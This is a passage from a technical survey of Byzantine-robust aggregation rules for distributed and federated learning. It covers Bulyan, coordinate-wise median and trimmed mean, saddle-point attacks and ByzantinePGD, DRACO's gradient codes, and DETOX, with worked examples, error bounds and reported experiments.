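In general, Krum selects the hostile vector as long as the added error is below roughly $\sqrt d\,\sigma$, which is about 446σ for the network with 199,210 parameters. El Mhamdi and colleagues extend this result from Euclidean distance (p = 2) to any $\ell_p$ norm, proving that the error an attacker can add grows at least as fast as $d^{1/p}$.

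This is consistent with the convergence theorem, since an error of $\sqrt d\,\sigma$ is within the theorem's limit of $c\sqrt d\,\sigma$. The attack cannot reverse the average direction of training while the gradient is longer than that limit, but once the gradient is shorter, the attacker can push one parameter the same way in every round.

How much damage the attacker's push does depends on the shape of the loss. With a strongly convex loss, the gradient grows as the model moves away from the minimiser, until it is large enough to cancel the push. With a non-convex loss, the push can carry the model over a ridge into a different valley, where the gradient may be small even though the model is poor. The model would then stay there even if the attack ended.

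### Bulyan

A value 90 standard deviations from the rest is easy to spot for a server that looks at that parameter alone. Bulyan, the defence that El Mhamdi and colleagues propose, therefore adds a second stage to Krum that treats each parameter separately:

1. The server runs Krum, moves the winning vector to a list of selected vectors, and repeats this with the remaining vectors until it has selected n − 2f.
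2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the n − 2f selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

The first stage can also use another rule in place of Krum.

At most f of the selected vectors are Byzantine. If the honest ones are in the majority, the median for each parameter lies within the range of the honest values. At least n − 3f of the selected values are honest, and the average uses only n − 4f values, so a Byzantine value can enter it only if it is at least as close to the median as some honest value. Bulyan therefore excludes an error of 90σ in one parameter, even if Krum selected the vector that contains it.

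El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Bulyan reduces the error an attacker can cause in each parameter to O(σ/√d). If σ is the length of the whole noise vector, this is the size of the noise in a single parameter. The limit applies to each parameter separately, so an attacker can still cause small errors in many parameters at once, as several later attacks do.

### Where n ≥ 4f + 3 comes from

Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients, so it tolerates 24 Byzantine clients among 100, half as many as Krum. Two requirements together produce this number. The second stage needs an honest majority even if all f Byzantine vectors are selected, so it needs at least 2f + 1 selected vectors. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 vectors to choose from, so it can run at most n − 2f − 2 times before too few remain. Both requirements can hold only if

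$$n-2f-2\ge2f+1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\ge4f+3$$

However, El Mhamdi and colleagues define Bulyan as selecting n − 2f vectors, two more than this derivation allows. They state that Krum always has at least 2f + 3 vectors to choose from, but only 2f + 2 remain in the second-to-last round and 2f + 1 in the last. They do not specify how many neighbours Krum should use in those rounds.

This matters most for small f. If the server always uses m − f − 2 neighbours when m vectors remain, the last round uses f − 1 neighbours. For f = 1 this is zero, so every vector scores zero, including the Byzantine one. A simple fix is to use at least one neighbour in every round. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) avoids the problem with a version that selects only n − 2f − 2 vectors and averages n − 4f − 2 values per parameter.

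### Bulyan on seven clients

Seven is the smallest number of clients for which Bulyan tolerates one Byzantine client. The server selects five vectors and averages three values per parameter. With at least one neighbour in each round, the selection goes as follows:

| Round | Vectors left | Neighbours | Winner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | (1.0, 2.0) | 0.20 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | (1.1, 2.1) | 0.23 |
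| 3 | 5 | 2 | (0.8, 2.2) | 0.15 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | (1.2, 1.8) | 0.10, tied with client 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 instead of 0 | (0.9, 1.9) | 0.17, tied with client 6 |

The selected values for the first parameter are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their median is 1.0, and the three values closest to it, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, have a mean of 1.0. The same calculation gives 2.0 for the second parameter, so Bulyan returns (1.0, 2.0).

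Without the fix for the last round, all three remaining vectors would have a score of zero. If the Byzantine client had the smallest identifier, the server would select (−20, −41) instead of (0.9, 1.9). The second stage would still leave −20 out of the average for the first parameter, because the values would be −20, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and −20 is too far from the median of 1.0. The result would be between 0.97 and 1.10, depending on how the server breaks a tie between 0.8 and 1.2. For the second parameter, it would be between 1.97 and 2.10.

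The version with fewer rounds selects only the first three winners and keeps one value per parameter, the median. It returns (1.0, 2.1).

### Bulyan's tests and its price

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the single-coordinate attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its effect on existing rules ranged from strong to complete. With Bulyan, training converged as if the server had used only the honest gradients, if the mini-batches were large enough.

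They also tested Bulyan without an attack, using 39 clients and f = 9, the largest value that 39 clients allow. Bulyan then loses accuracy compared with averaging unless the clients use larger mini-batches, because it uses so little of what they send. It selects 21 of the 39 vectors and, for each parameter, averages only the three values around the median. These carry more information than three random values, since the median of 21 values is about as accurate as the mean of 14 when the noise is normally distributed. If Krum's selection is treated as random, Bulyan's aggregate therefore has nearly three times the variance of the mean of all 39 gradients, and mini-batches would have to be nearly three times as large to compensate. Krum, which uses a single vector, would need them to be about 39 times as large.

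Dong and colleagues' argument for classing Bulyan as a method for non-convex losses does not hold as it stands, because taking a median is not a linear operation. A better argument is that Blanchard and colleagues' convergence proof works for any (α, f)-Byzantine resilient rule, whether or not the loss is convex. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives Bulyan the same condition on the noise as Krum, with the same multiple c. Bulyan's protection of individual parameters therefore does not extend the convergence guarantee, which still stops once the gradient's norm falls to about $c\sqrt d\,\sigma$.

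### Krum and Bulyan layer by layer

Comparing fewer parameters at a time also leaves an attacker less room to introduce error. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) splits each vector by neural network layer. The server applies Krum, Bulyan or another rule to each layer separately, then joins the results.

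Their main concern is that layers differ greatly in size. In one of their convolutional networks, the first dense layer has about ten times as many parameters as the second convolutional layer. When the server measures distances over the whole network, the dense layer dominates the scores, whether or not it matters more for accuracy. The server can then miss a hostile change to a small layer.

The 199,210-parameter network shows how much the split can help against the single-coordinate attack, where the largest hidden error is roughly σ times the square root of the number of parameters compared:

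| Part of the network | Parameters | Largest hidden error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 199,210 | about 446σ |
| First hidden layer | 157,000 | about 396σ |
| Second hidden layer | 40,200 | about 200σ |
| Output layer | 2,010 | about 45σ |

Layer-wise Krum improves protection tenfold for the output layer but very little for the first hidden layer, so it does not replace Bulyan's second stage.

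García-Márquez and colleagues prove that if a rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, so is its layer-wise version. The inner product between the aggregate and the true gradient is the sum of the layers' inner products, so if every layer moves downhill on average, the whole model does too. But layer-wise Krum requires the gradient of every layer to be large compared with the noise in that layer. One layer that has almost finished training can violate this condition even when the gradient of the whole network satisfies it.

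Their full method, Layerwise Cosine Aggregation, also replaces the Euclidean distance with the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This distance depends only on direction, so a vector that points the right way but is a thousand times too long would get a good score. The server therefore first shortens any vector longer than the median length. As long as fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, this median lies within the range of the honest lengths.

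They applied the method to Krum, Bulyan and a version of GeoMed that must choose one of the clients' vectors, and tested it on four image datasets (EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA-S) with both i.i.d. and heterogeneous data. It improved on the original rule in every scenario, raising accuracy by up to 16% with little extra computation.

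## Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

Bulyan treats each parameter separately only after Krum has selected the vectors. Yin and colleagues skip the selection and treat the n values that the clients send for each parameter as a plain list of numbers. They analyse two rules:

- The *coordinate-wise median* takes the ordinary median of each list.
- The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* drops the largest βn and the smallest βn values from each list, for some fraction β below one half, and averages the rest.

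In the seven-client example, the values for the first parameter are −20, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and those for the second are −41, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The median is (1.0, 2.0). The trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest values for each parameter and averages the other five, is (0.96, 2.0). Both are close to the honest mean of (1.0, 2.05). The trimmed mean is slightly low because the server drops an honest high value along with the hostile low one.

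If βn is at least f, the trimmed mean averages only values within the honest range. When a hostile value remains after trimming, at most f − 1 of the values dropped above it are hostile, so at least one honest value is as high or higher. The same argument applies to the values dropped below it. The server therefore needs an upper bound on f to choose β, and if that bound is too low, a hostile value of any size can remain in the average. The server can use the median without such a bound, because the median lies within the honest range whenever f is below n/2.

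### Bias without an attacker

Like the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median differs from the mean when honest gradients are skewed. If five honest clients send 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 2.5 for some parameter, the mean is 1.0 but the median is 0.7. The trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest values, is 0.77.

Adding clients does not remove this bias, but using more examples per client reduces it. Suppose the derivative on a single example follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. As the number of clients grows, the median settles at 0.69 with one example per client, 0.967 with ten, and 0.997 with 100. With b examples per client, the bias is about 1/(3b).

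Sparse gradients are an extreme case. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is zero, and training stops although every client has a gradient of length 1.

### The error rates

Yin and colleagues assume i.i.d. data, with b examples on each client and N = nb in total. For a single parameter, the averages that honest clients send are roughly normal, with standard deviation σ/√b. Three errors can shift the median's position in the ranking of honest values:

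1. Byzantine clients can shift it by a fraction f/n.
2. The finite number of honest clients shifts it at random, by about 1/√n.
3. Skewness shifts it by at most 0.4748γ/√b, where γ is the average cubed distance of a single derivative from its mean, divided by σ³.

Near the centre of a normal distribution, a shift of one percentage point in rank changes the value by only about 0.025 standard deviations. With high probability, the total error of the median is at most

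$$C\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt b}\left(\frac fn+\sqrt{\frac{t}{n-f}}+0.4748\,\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt b}\right)$$

where a larger t makes failure less likely, and C is about 4 if the bracket is at most one third. Older arguments about medians of averages show only that the median is about as accurate as one client, an error of order 1/√b even without attackers. The comparison with a normal distribution gives the better rate.

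As in the proof for GeoMed, the bound must hold at every possible model at once, which requires a t of order d. For a fixed number of parameters, and ignoring logarithms, the two rules compare as follows:

| | Median | Trimmed mean, with β proportional to f/n |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate Δ | $\frac{f}{n\sqrt b}+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac1b$ | $\frac{f}{n\sqrt b}+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}$ |
| Assumption about the gradients | Bounded variance and skewness | Sub-exponential derivatives |
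| Upper bound on f | Not needed | Needed |

A *sub-exponential* derivative takes extreme values no more often than an exponential random variable does, up to scale. This is a stronger assumption than bounded skewness.

The same three theorems hold for the trimmed mean as for the median, but with a different Δ. The rates therefore apply to the distance to the minimiser for strongly convex losses, the gap in loss for convex losses, and the size of the gradient for non-convex losses.

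With 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, and 100 examples per client, each of the median's three terms is 0.01. With 25 examples per client, the first two terms rise to 0.02 and the bias term to 0.04. The trimmed mean is therefore the better choice when clients have little data. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, consider it quite likely in practice that clients have fewer examples than there are clients, the case in which the median's rate is worse.

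The median's theorems also require the bracketed term in the error bound to stay below one half. Since t is of order d, the number of honest clients must exceed 4d times a logarithmic factor. Softmax regression on MNIST, which has d = 7,840 weights, would need more than 31,000 honest clients even without the logarithmic factor. The trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to d.

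### In what sense the rates are optimal

Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound using a simple, strongly convex problem, estimating the mean of a normal distribution. Each client is Byzantine with probability f/n. Whatever algorithm the server uses, there is a constant probability that its error is at least of order

$$\frac{f}{n\sqrt b}+\sqrt{\frac dN}$$

The first term is the bias that Byzantine clients can cause, and the second is the sampling error that would remain without them. For fixed d, the trimmed mean matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The median matches it if b is at least of order n, because its bias term is then no larger than the sampling error.

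The rate is also optimal for losses that are not strongly convex. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) states the same lower bound for the size of the gradient, which is the quantity bounded in the non-convex theorems. For convex losses, Alistarh and colleagues' lower bound on the number of examples implies a gap in loss of at least order $f/(n\sqrt b)+1/\sqrt N$, which is the same rate.

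GeoMed has a weaker guarantee. For fixed $d$, its error floor is of order $\sqrt{f/n}/\sqrt b$, where $f/n$ is the Byzantine fraction. With 10% Byzantine clients, $\sqrt{f/n}$ is about 0.32, while $f/n$ is 0.1.

### The cost of many parameters

"Optimal" here leaves out d, and Alistarh and colleagues object that the median needs far more data when a model has many parameters. They compare how many examples each client needs to bring the gap in loss below ε, treating the smoothness, the noise and the size of the search region as constants:

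| Method | Convex | Strongly convex |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $1+\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2n}+\frac{(f/n)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $1+\frac{d}{\mu\varepsilon n}+\frac{(f/n)^2}{\mu\varepsilon}$ |
| Byzantine SGD | $\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2n}+\frac{(f/n)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac1\mu+\frac{1}{\mu\varepsilon n}+\frac{(f/n)^2}{\mu\varepsilon}$ |

Suppose a convex loss has 7,840 parameters, ten of 100 clients are Byzantine, and ε = 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give about 784,000 examples per client for the median and 300 for Byzantine SGD. Byzantine SGD uses each example only once, while the median-based method goes through all the data in every round.

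Alistarh and colleagues attribute the factor d largely to taking the median coordinate by coordinate. But in Yin and colleagues' proof, it comes from reusing the data, which requires the bound to hold for every model at once. For a single fixed model, the bound would depend on d only through the total noise and a logarithm. Byzantine SGD avoids this requirement by drawing fresh examples.

Treating coordinates separately also has a drawback, because attackers can shift every parameter at once. Suppose the honest values have normal noise with standard deviation 1 in each of 10,000 parameters, and 10% of the clients send huge positive values everywhere. The median then moves by about 0.14 in each parameter, and a trimmed mean with β = 0.1 moves by about 0.21. Across all the parameters, these small shifts add up to error vectors of length 14 and 21.

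*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that the error rate of the coordinate-wise rules is √d times the lower bound in the worst case. If we assume only that the noise has bounded variance in every direction, the error of these rules is of order $\sqrt{df/n}$ times the noise in one direction, while the best methods achieve $\sqrt{f/n}$ times that noise.

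One such method is *iterative filtering*, which repeatedly removes outliers. In a follow-up paper, Yin and colleagues prove that its error is of order $\sqrt{f/n}/\sqrt b+\sqrt{d/N}$ when at most a quarter of the clients are Byzantine. The attackers' term no longer grows with $d$, but it now scales with the square root of $f/n$. They therefore recommend the median and trimmed mean for models with few parameters and filtering for models with many.

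Zhao and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Hopkins and Li that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method for estimating the mean of sub-exponential data can combine the best dependence on the Byzantine fraction f/n with an error within a constant factor of the best possible in d. Zhao and colleagues' own rule minimises a loss that is quadratic for nearby vectors and linear for distant ones. It achieves the optimal dependence on f/n when f/n is small and does not require f as an input, but its error still grows faster with d than necessary.

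### Tests on convex and non-convex models

Yin and colleagues tested their rules on MNIST with a convex and a non-convex loss. The first two tests below use their false-label attack, which replaces each digit label y with 9 − y. They set the trimmed mean's β to the true Byzantine fraction.

| Model | Clients | Byzantine | Mean, no attack | Mean, attack | Median, attack | Trimmed mean, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
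| Logistic regression | 40 | 2 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network | 10 | 1 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression, one round | 10 | 1 | 91.8% | 83.7% | 89.0% | – |

In the one-round test, each client trained a model to completion on its own data, and the server took the median of the models once. The Byzantine client used random labels. Yin and colleagues prove the same error rate for this method, which needs only one round of communication, as for the median of gradients, but only for strongly convex quadratic losses. The test used logistic regression, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the improvement from 83.7% to 89.0% is evidence that the method also works for other losses.

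The median and trimmed mean both recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on logistic regression, but on the neural network the median stayed almost seven percentage points below the attack-free result. Yin and colleagues did not run the median without an attack, so it is unclear how much of this gap is due to the attack and how much to the median itself.

A test by Yang and colleagues suggests that the aggregation rule itself can reduce accuracy. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. With no attack, the median and Krum lost the most accuracy compared with the mean, while the trimmed mean lost very little. They then had four clients send random vectors, with tiny entries in odd rounds and entries of up to 20 in even rounds. The median lost the most accuracy under this attack, followed by the trimmed mean and Krum, though none collapsed as the mean did. The median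 also did poorly in Allen-Zhu and colleagues' tests.

Zhao and colleagues ran tests with more clients and with attacks designed for particular rules. They divided MNIST among 500 clients, with 120 images each, and trained a network with 32 hidden units. With 20% Byzantine clients, the median and the trimmed mean were only slightly less accurate than their own rule. With 40% Byzantine clients and an attack designed for the trimmed mean, both did much worse, especially the trimmed mean.

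### Attacks that hold training at a saddle point

The non-convex theorems guarantee a small gradient, but the true gradient is also small near a saddle point or a maximum. There, an attacker can cancel it with a small error in the aggregate.

Yin and colleagues illustrate this in their follow-up with the loss $F(w)=(w^2-1)^2/4$, which has minima at 1 and −1 and a maximum at 0. At w = 0.05 the gradient is about −0.05, so a correct step would move the model toward 1. Suppose six honest clients send −0.20, −0.12, −0.08, 0.00, 0.04 and 0.06, whose mean is −0.05, and a Byzantine client sends 5. The median of the seven values is 0.00, so the model stays where it is. If the clients reuse their data, they send the same gradients in the next round, so the attacker can keep the model there indefinitely.

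If attackers can shift the aggregate by up to Δ, with Δ at most one half, they can stop the model anywhere between −Δ and Δ. The loss there is at least 9/64 above its minimum, however small Δ is, but for the convex loss $(w-1)^2$ the gap in loss shrinks at least in proportion to Δ.

The usual way to escape a saddle point is to move the model a small random distance and continue training, but attackers can defeat this too by making the saddle look like a local minimum to the server. The follow-up considers a saddle where the loss curves downward in one direction with strength λ, and the server moves the model to a random point within a distance r. With exact gradients, the model escapes with probability 1. If Δ is at least λr, the attackers can always keep the model near the saddle. They succeed with probability 61% if Δ is half of λr, and 13% if it is a tenth.

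Yin and colleagues' defence, ByzantinePGD, therefore uses larger random moves and repeats them:

1. The server trains with a robust rule, such as the median or trimmed mean, until the aggregate is no longer than 3Δ.
2. It moves the model to a random nearby point and trains for a limited number of rounds.
3. If the model travels far enough from that point, the server treats the old position as a saddle and resumes training from the new one.
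4. If the model fails to travel far enough in several attempts, the server returns the old position.

The server judges an escape by how far the model has moved, because checking whether the loss has fallen would also require robust estimates of the loss. After order 1/Δ² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, the returned model has a gradient norm of at most 4Δ with high probability, and the loss has downward curvature of at most order $\Delta^{2/5}$ in any direction, for fixed d.

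The constants make the curvature guarantee very weak. If the gradient and the curvature both change at a rate of at most 1, Δ must be below 10⁻¹² before the guarantee improves on what smoothness implies, even for a model with one parameter. Yin and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants. They prove that no algorithm that relies on aggregates with error Δ can guarantee a gradient below Δ/2 or a downward curvature below √Δ/2. They left open whether the exponent 2/5 can be improved to 1/2. *Escaping Saddle Points in Distributed Newton's Method* (2021) pursues the same goal with second derivatives, which usually reduce the number of rounds.

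A table in the follow-up also lists a non-convex guarantee of a small gradient for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, and no non-convex guarantee for GeoMed or Byzantine SGD. Dong and colleagues' labels match the table for all five methods, which suggests that their loss column records the proofs available at the time.

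## DRACO: redundant gradients and exact decoding

The median and the trimmed mean leave a small error in every aggregate, and attackers can use that error to hold training at a saddle point. The server cannot remove the error if every client works on different data, because it has no second copy of any gradient to compare. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) therefore gives several clients the same data. Honest clients with the same data send the same answer, so the server can identify false answers and recover the exact sum of the gradients, much as an error-correcting code recovers a damaged message.

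In each round, the server divides a batch of training examples into n parts, and $g_i$ now stands for the gradient of part i. The goal is to compute the sum $g_1+\dots+g_n$. The *redundancy* r is the average number of parts that each client processes. Since there are as many parts as clients, r is also the average number of clients that process each part. Ordinary distributed training has r = 1.

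### The repetition code with six clients

The simpler of DRACO's two codes divides the clients into groups of 2f + 1. Each client in a group computes the gradients for the same parts and sends their sum. The server takes a majority vote in each group and adds up the winning sums.

With six clients and f = 1, there are two groups of three. Each group holds half of the six parts, so every client computes three part-gradients instead of one. Suppose the part-gradients are the six honest vectors from the earlier example, and client 3 is Byzantine:

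| Client | Parts | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | (3.0, 6.0) |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | (3.0, 6.0) |
| 3 (Byzantine) | 1, 2, 3 | (-20, -41) |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6 | (3.0, 6.3) |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | (3.0, 6.3) |
| 6 | 4, 5, 6 | (3.0, 6.3) |

The winning vectors are (3.0, 6.0) and (3.0, 6.3). Their sum divided by six is (1.0, 2.05), exactly the mean of all six part-gradients. The server loses no data to the Byzantine client, because clients 1 and 2 processed the same parts.

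The server can find each majority in a single pass. It keeps one candidate vector and a counter. Whenever the counter is at zero, it takes the next vector as the candidate. It adds 1 to the counter for each vector that equals the candidate and subtracts 1 otherwise. This takes time proportional to nd, compared with n²d for Krum.

The protection ends once there are more than f Byzantine clients. For example, if clients 2 and 3 both sent (-20, -41), that vector would win the first vote.

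### Why every gradient needs 2f + 1 copies

Chen, Wang and colleagues prove that no code can work with less redundancy. Suppose that the model has one parameter, that only 2f clients compute the gradient of part 1, and that this gradient is either 1 or −1. The other part-gradients are the same in both cases.

- If the gradient is 1, the first f of these clients are Byzantine, and they send what they would honestly have sent for −1.
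- If the gradient is −1, the other f are Byzantine, and they send what they would honestly have sent for 1.

The server receives the same messages in both cases because the remaining clients never see part 1. The correct sums differ by 2, so any decoder must be wrong in at least one case, however the clients encode their gradients and however much computing power the server has.

Clients that merely crash or respond too late are easier to handle, because the server can detect whose messages are missing. According to *Communication-Efficient Approximate Gradient Coding* (2026), protecting against f of them requires only f + 1 copies.

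### The cyclic code

The repetition code requires n to be a multiple of 2f + 1. DRACO's cyclic code avoids this by arranging the parts in a circle and giving each client 2f + 1 consecutive parts. No two clients have the same task (unless 2f + 1 = n), so the server cannot compare their messages directly. Each client therefore sends a weighted sum of its part-gradients, with weights chosen so that all the honest messages fit a common pattern.

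For four clients and f = 1, a version with ordinary numbers shows how this works. Client k processes every part except part k and sends

$$m_k=\sum_{i=1}^4(k-i)\,g_i=k\,(g_1+g_2+g_3+g_4)-(g_1+2g_2+3g_3+4g_4)$$

The weight of $g_k$ is zero, so client k does not need it. The honest messages lie on a straight line when plotted against k, and the slope of that line is the sum that the server has to recover.

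If the part-gradients are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1, the correct messages are −6.1, −2.0, 2.1 and 6.2, and the slope is 4.1. If client 3 sends −20 instead of 2.1, the other three messages still lie on the line with slope 4.1. Any other line passes through at most one honest message and the Byzantine one, so the server can identify the correct line.

In general, the honest messages are values of a polynomial of degree n − 2f − 1 whose leading coefficient is the sum of the gradients. This polynomial matches at least n − f messages, while any other polynomial of the same degree can match at most n − 2f − 1 honest messages and f Byzantine ones, for a total of n − f − 1.

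Checking every possible polynomial would take too long, so the server first locates the Byzantine clients. It takes the inner product of each message with the same random vector, which reduces the message to one number. It then finds the errors among these n numbers by solving a small system of equations. With probability 1, no Byzantine client's error becomes zero in the inner product. The server then combines the honest messages to get the sum.

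Chen, Wang and colleagues replace 1, 2, 3 and 4 with complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle, so the server can use Fourier transforms. Complex messages could double the traffic, but a client can avoid this by packing two real parameters into each complex number.

### Any loss and any optimiser

With at most f Byzantine clients, the server takes exactly the step it would have taken without them. Every guarantee of ordinary training therefore still holds, for strongly convex, convex and non-convex losses. The same is true for other methods that use sums of gradients, such as momentum and accelerated gradient descent, so they don't need new proofs. Dong and colleagues' label "convex, non-convex" is thus better supported for DRACO than for any other method in their table.

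With DRACO, attackers add no error floor, and they cannot shift a single parameter or hold the model at a saddle point. DRACO does not improve on ordinary training, so on a non-convex loss the model may still end up at a poor stationary point, and mini-batch noise remains.

The guarantee covers incorrect gradient calculations but not corrupted data. If someone changes the labels before the server distributes the examples, the honest clients that receive those examples all compute the same misleading gradient, and decoding does not correct it.

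### The limit on f

Despite the "N/A" in the table of Dong and colleagues, DRACO has an upper limit on f. A part cannot have more copies than there are clients, so 2f + 1 is at most n and

$$f\le\frac{n-1}{2}$$

Chen, Wang and colleagues state this limit as a corollary of their lower bound, so the table entry should be "< 50%". *Game of Coding* (2026) describes the same weakness in coded computing generally, where error correction works only if honest machines outnumber hostile ones by a sufficient margin.

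Each client's workload rises well before f reaches this limit. With 45 clients, each must process three parts for f = 1, 11 parts for f = 5 and all 45 parts for f = 22, at which point distributing the calculation no longer saves any time. The server also has to choose f in advance, because f determines which clients receive which data.

### Speed against the geometric median

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested DRACO on Amazon's cloud with 45 client machines and one server. In each round, one, three or five randomly chosen clients were Byzantine. They sent either their true gradient times −100 or a vector with −100 in every coordinate. The comparison method was GeoMed, and the test measured how much sooner DRACO reached the same accuracy:

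| Model and data | Repetition code | Cyclic code |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 2.2 to 6.1 times faster | 1.9 to 4.8 times faster |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.6 to 5.5 times faster | 2.0 to 4.4 times faster |
| Convolutional network, film reviews | 5.4 to 19 times faster | 4.2 to 13 times faster |

The ResNet-18 figures cover the reversed-gradient attack and accuracies up to 88%. DRACO also reached 90%, which GeoMed never did. All three models have non-convex losses.

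Timings for a much larger network, ResNet-152, show where the advantage comes from. These are seconds per round with five Byzantine clients and the constant attack:

| Method | Gradients | Communication | Encoding | Aggregation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (not robust) | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| GeoMed | 1.7 | 39.7 | 0 | 212.3 | 253.8 |
| DRACO, repetition | 20.8 | 39.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 68.2 |
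| DRACO, cyclic | 23.1 | 39.4 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 75.0 |

DRACO's clients took about 12 to 13 times as long to compute gradients as GeoMed's, but its server took over 200 seconds less to aggregate them. That difference probably comes more from how GeoMed was implemented than from the geometric median itself. The server computed a plain mean in 0.1 seconds, so Weiszfeld's iteration, which usually needs only a few steps, should take about a second. At that speed, GeoMed would have needed less time per round than DRACO, although it might still have failed to reach 90% accuracy.

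Damaskinos and colleagues compared DRACO with their own system, AggregaThor, on 19 clients without an attack. DRACO reached the same final accuracy but processed at most a tenth as many gradients per second as Multi-Krum, Bulyan or the median. They attribute this mainly to each client computing 2f + 1 gradients. However, raising f from 1 to 4, which triples that number, hardly changed DRACO's speed, so something else must have contributed. The software may be part of the reason, because DRACO ran on PyTorch and the other methods on TensorFlow.

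How much redundancy slows training also depends on the network connection. In another test by Chen, Wang and colleagues, with 15 clients, raising f from 1 to 7 did not greatly increase the time ResNet-18 needed to reach 70% accuracy. Communication took most of the time, and each client sends one vector however many parts it processes.

### Private data and the last bit

DRACO needs 2f + 1 clients to process the same examples, but in federated learning each client's examples stay on its own device. To guard against a single attacker, a phone would have to send its owner's photos to at least two other phones. Damaskinos and colleagues consider this a serious practical problem because it rules out learning from private local data. DRACO suits a data centre whose operator owns the data but does not trust every machine.

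Encoding the data may reduce the exposure. *Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers* (2026) proposes giving machines encoded shares of the data, which limits the information a bounded number of curious machines can obtain and also tolerates some Byzantine ones. Whoever encodes the data still needs access to it.

A majority vote also requires honest workers to return gradients that are identical to the last bit, and ordinary computer arithmetic doesn't ensure this. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split a sum across thousands of threads, in a pattern that depends on the hardware.

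Settings that make results exactly repeatable on one machine do not make them identical across different machines. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of graphics processor can reach similar accuracy but make very different predictions. The same problem would arise with phones from many manufacturers.

The server could treat two vectors as equal if they differ by less than a small tolerance, but a Byzantine client could then hide an error smaller than that tolerance. The cyclic code has a similar problem because its decoder looks for clients with nonzero error. Rounding gives every client a small error, so the server again needs a threshold.

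Software can solve the rounding problem at some loss of speed. *Verde* (2025) presents a library that fixes the order of operations so that different processors produce the same bits. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed for one such rewrite, made for language models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a complete training run whose individual steps anyone can check on Nvidia graphics processors, Apple chips or ordinary processors. The need to share data is therefore harder to overcome than the rounding problem.

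### Later designs with fewer copies

Chen, Wang and colleagues suggested that the server might need less redundancy if it recovered the gradient only approximately. *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) pursued this idea. The server sorts the clients randomly into groups of r and takes a majority vote in each, as in the repetition code. Since r is smaller than 2f + 1, Byzantine clients may win some of the votes, so the server combines the winners with a robust rule. For example, it can split the winners into batches, average each batch, and take the coordinate-wise median of the averages.

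Even small groups filter out most attackers. With 45 clients, five of them Byzantine, and groups of three, the attackers win an average of only 0.43 of the 15 votes. Rajput and colleagues prove that groups of $3+2\log_2 f$ clients keep the number of lost votes below a constant with high probability. For f = 100, the groups need 17 clients instead of 201. However, the proof holds only if at most one client in 80 is Byzantine, so 100 attackers would require at least 8,000 clients.

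Their tests used 45 clients, five of them Byzantine, and groups of three, which is outside the range of that proof. The attackers colluded to hide a small shift in the noise:

| Rule | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with DETOX | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |

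DETOX gives up exact recovery, and its guarantee relies on random groups. An attacker who knows the groups and can choose which clients to corrupt needs only two clients for a majority in a group of three. In *ByzShield*, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020) address this stronger attacker by assigning overlapping tasks to clients according to an *expander graph*, a sparse but well-connected network. They report an average accuracy gain of 20% under the most sophisticated attacks.

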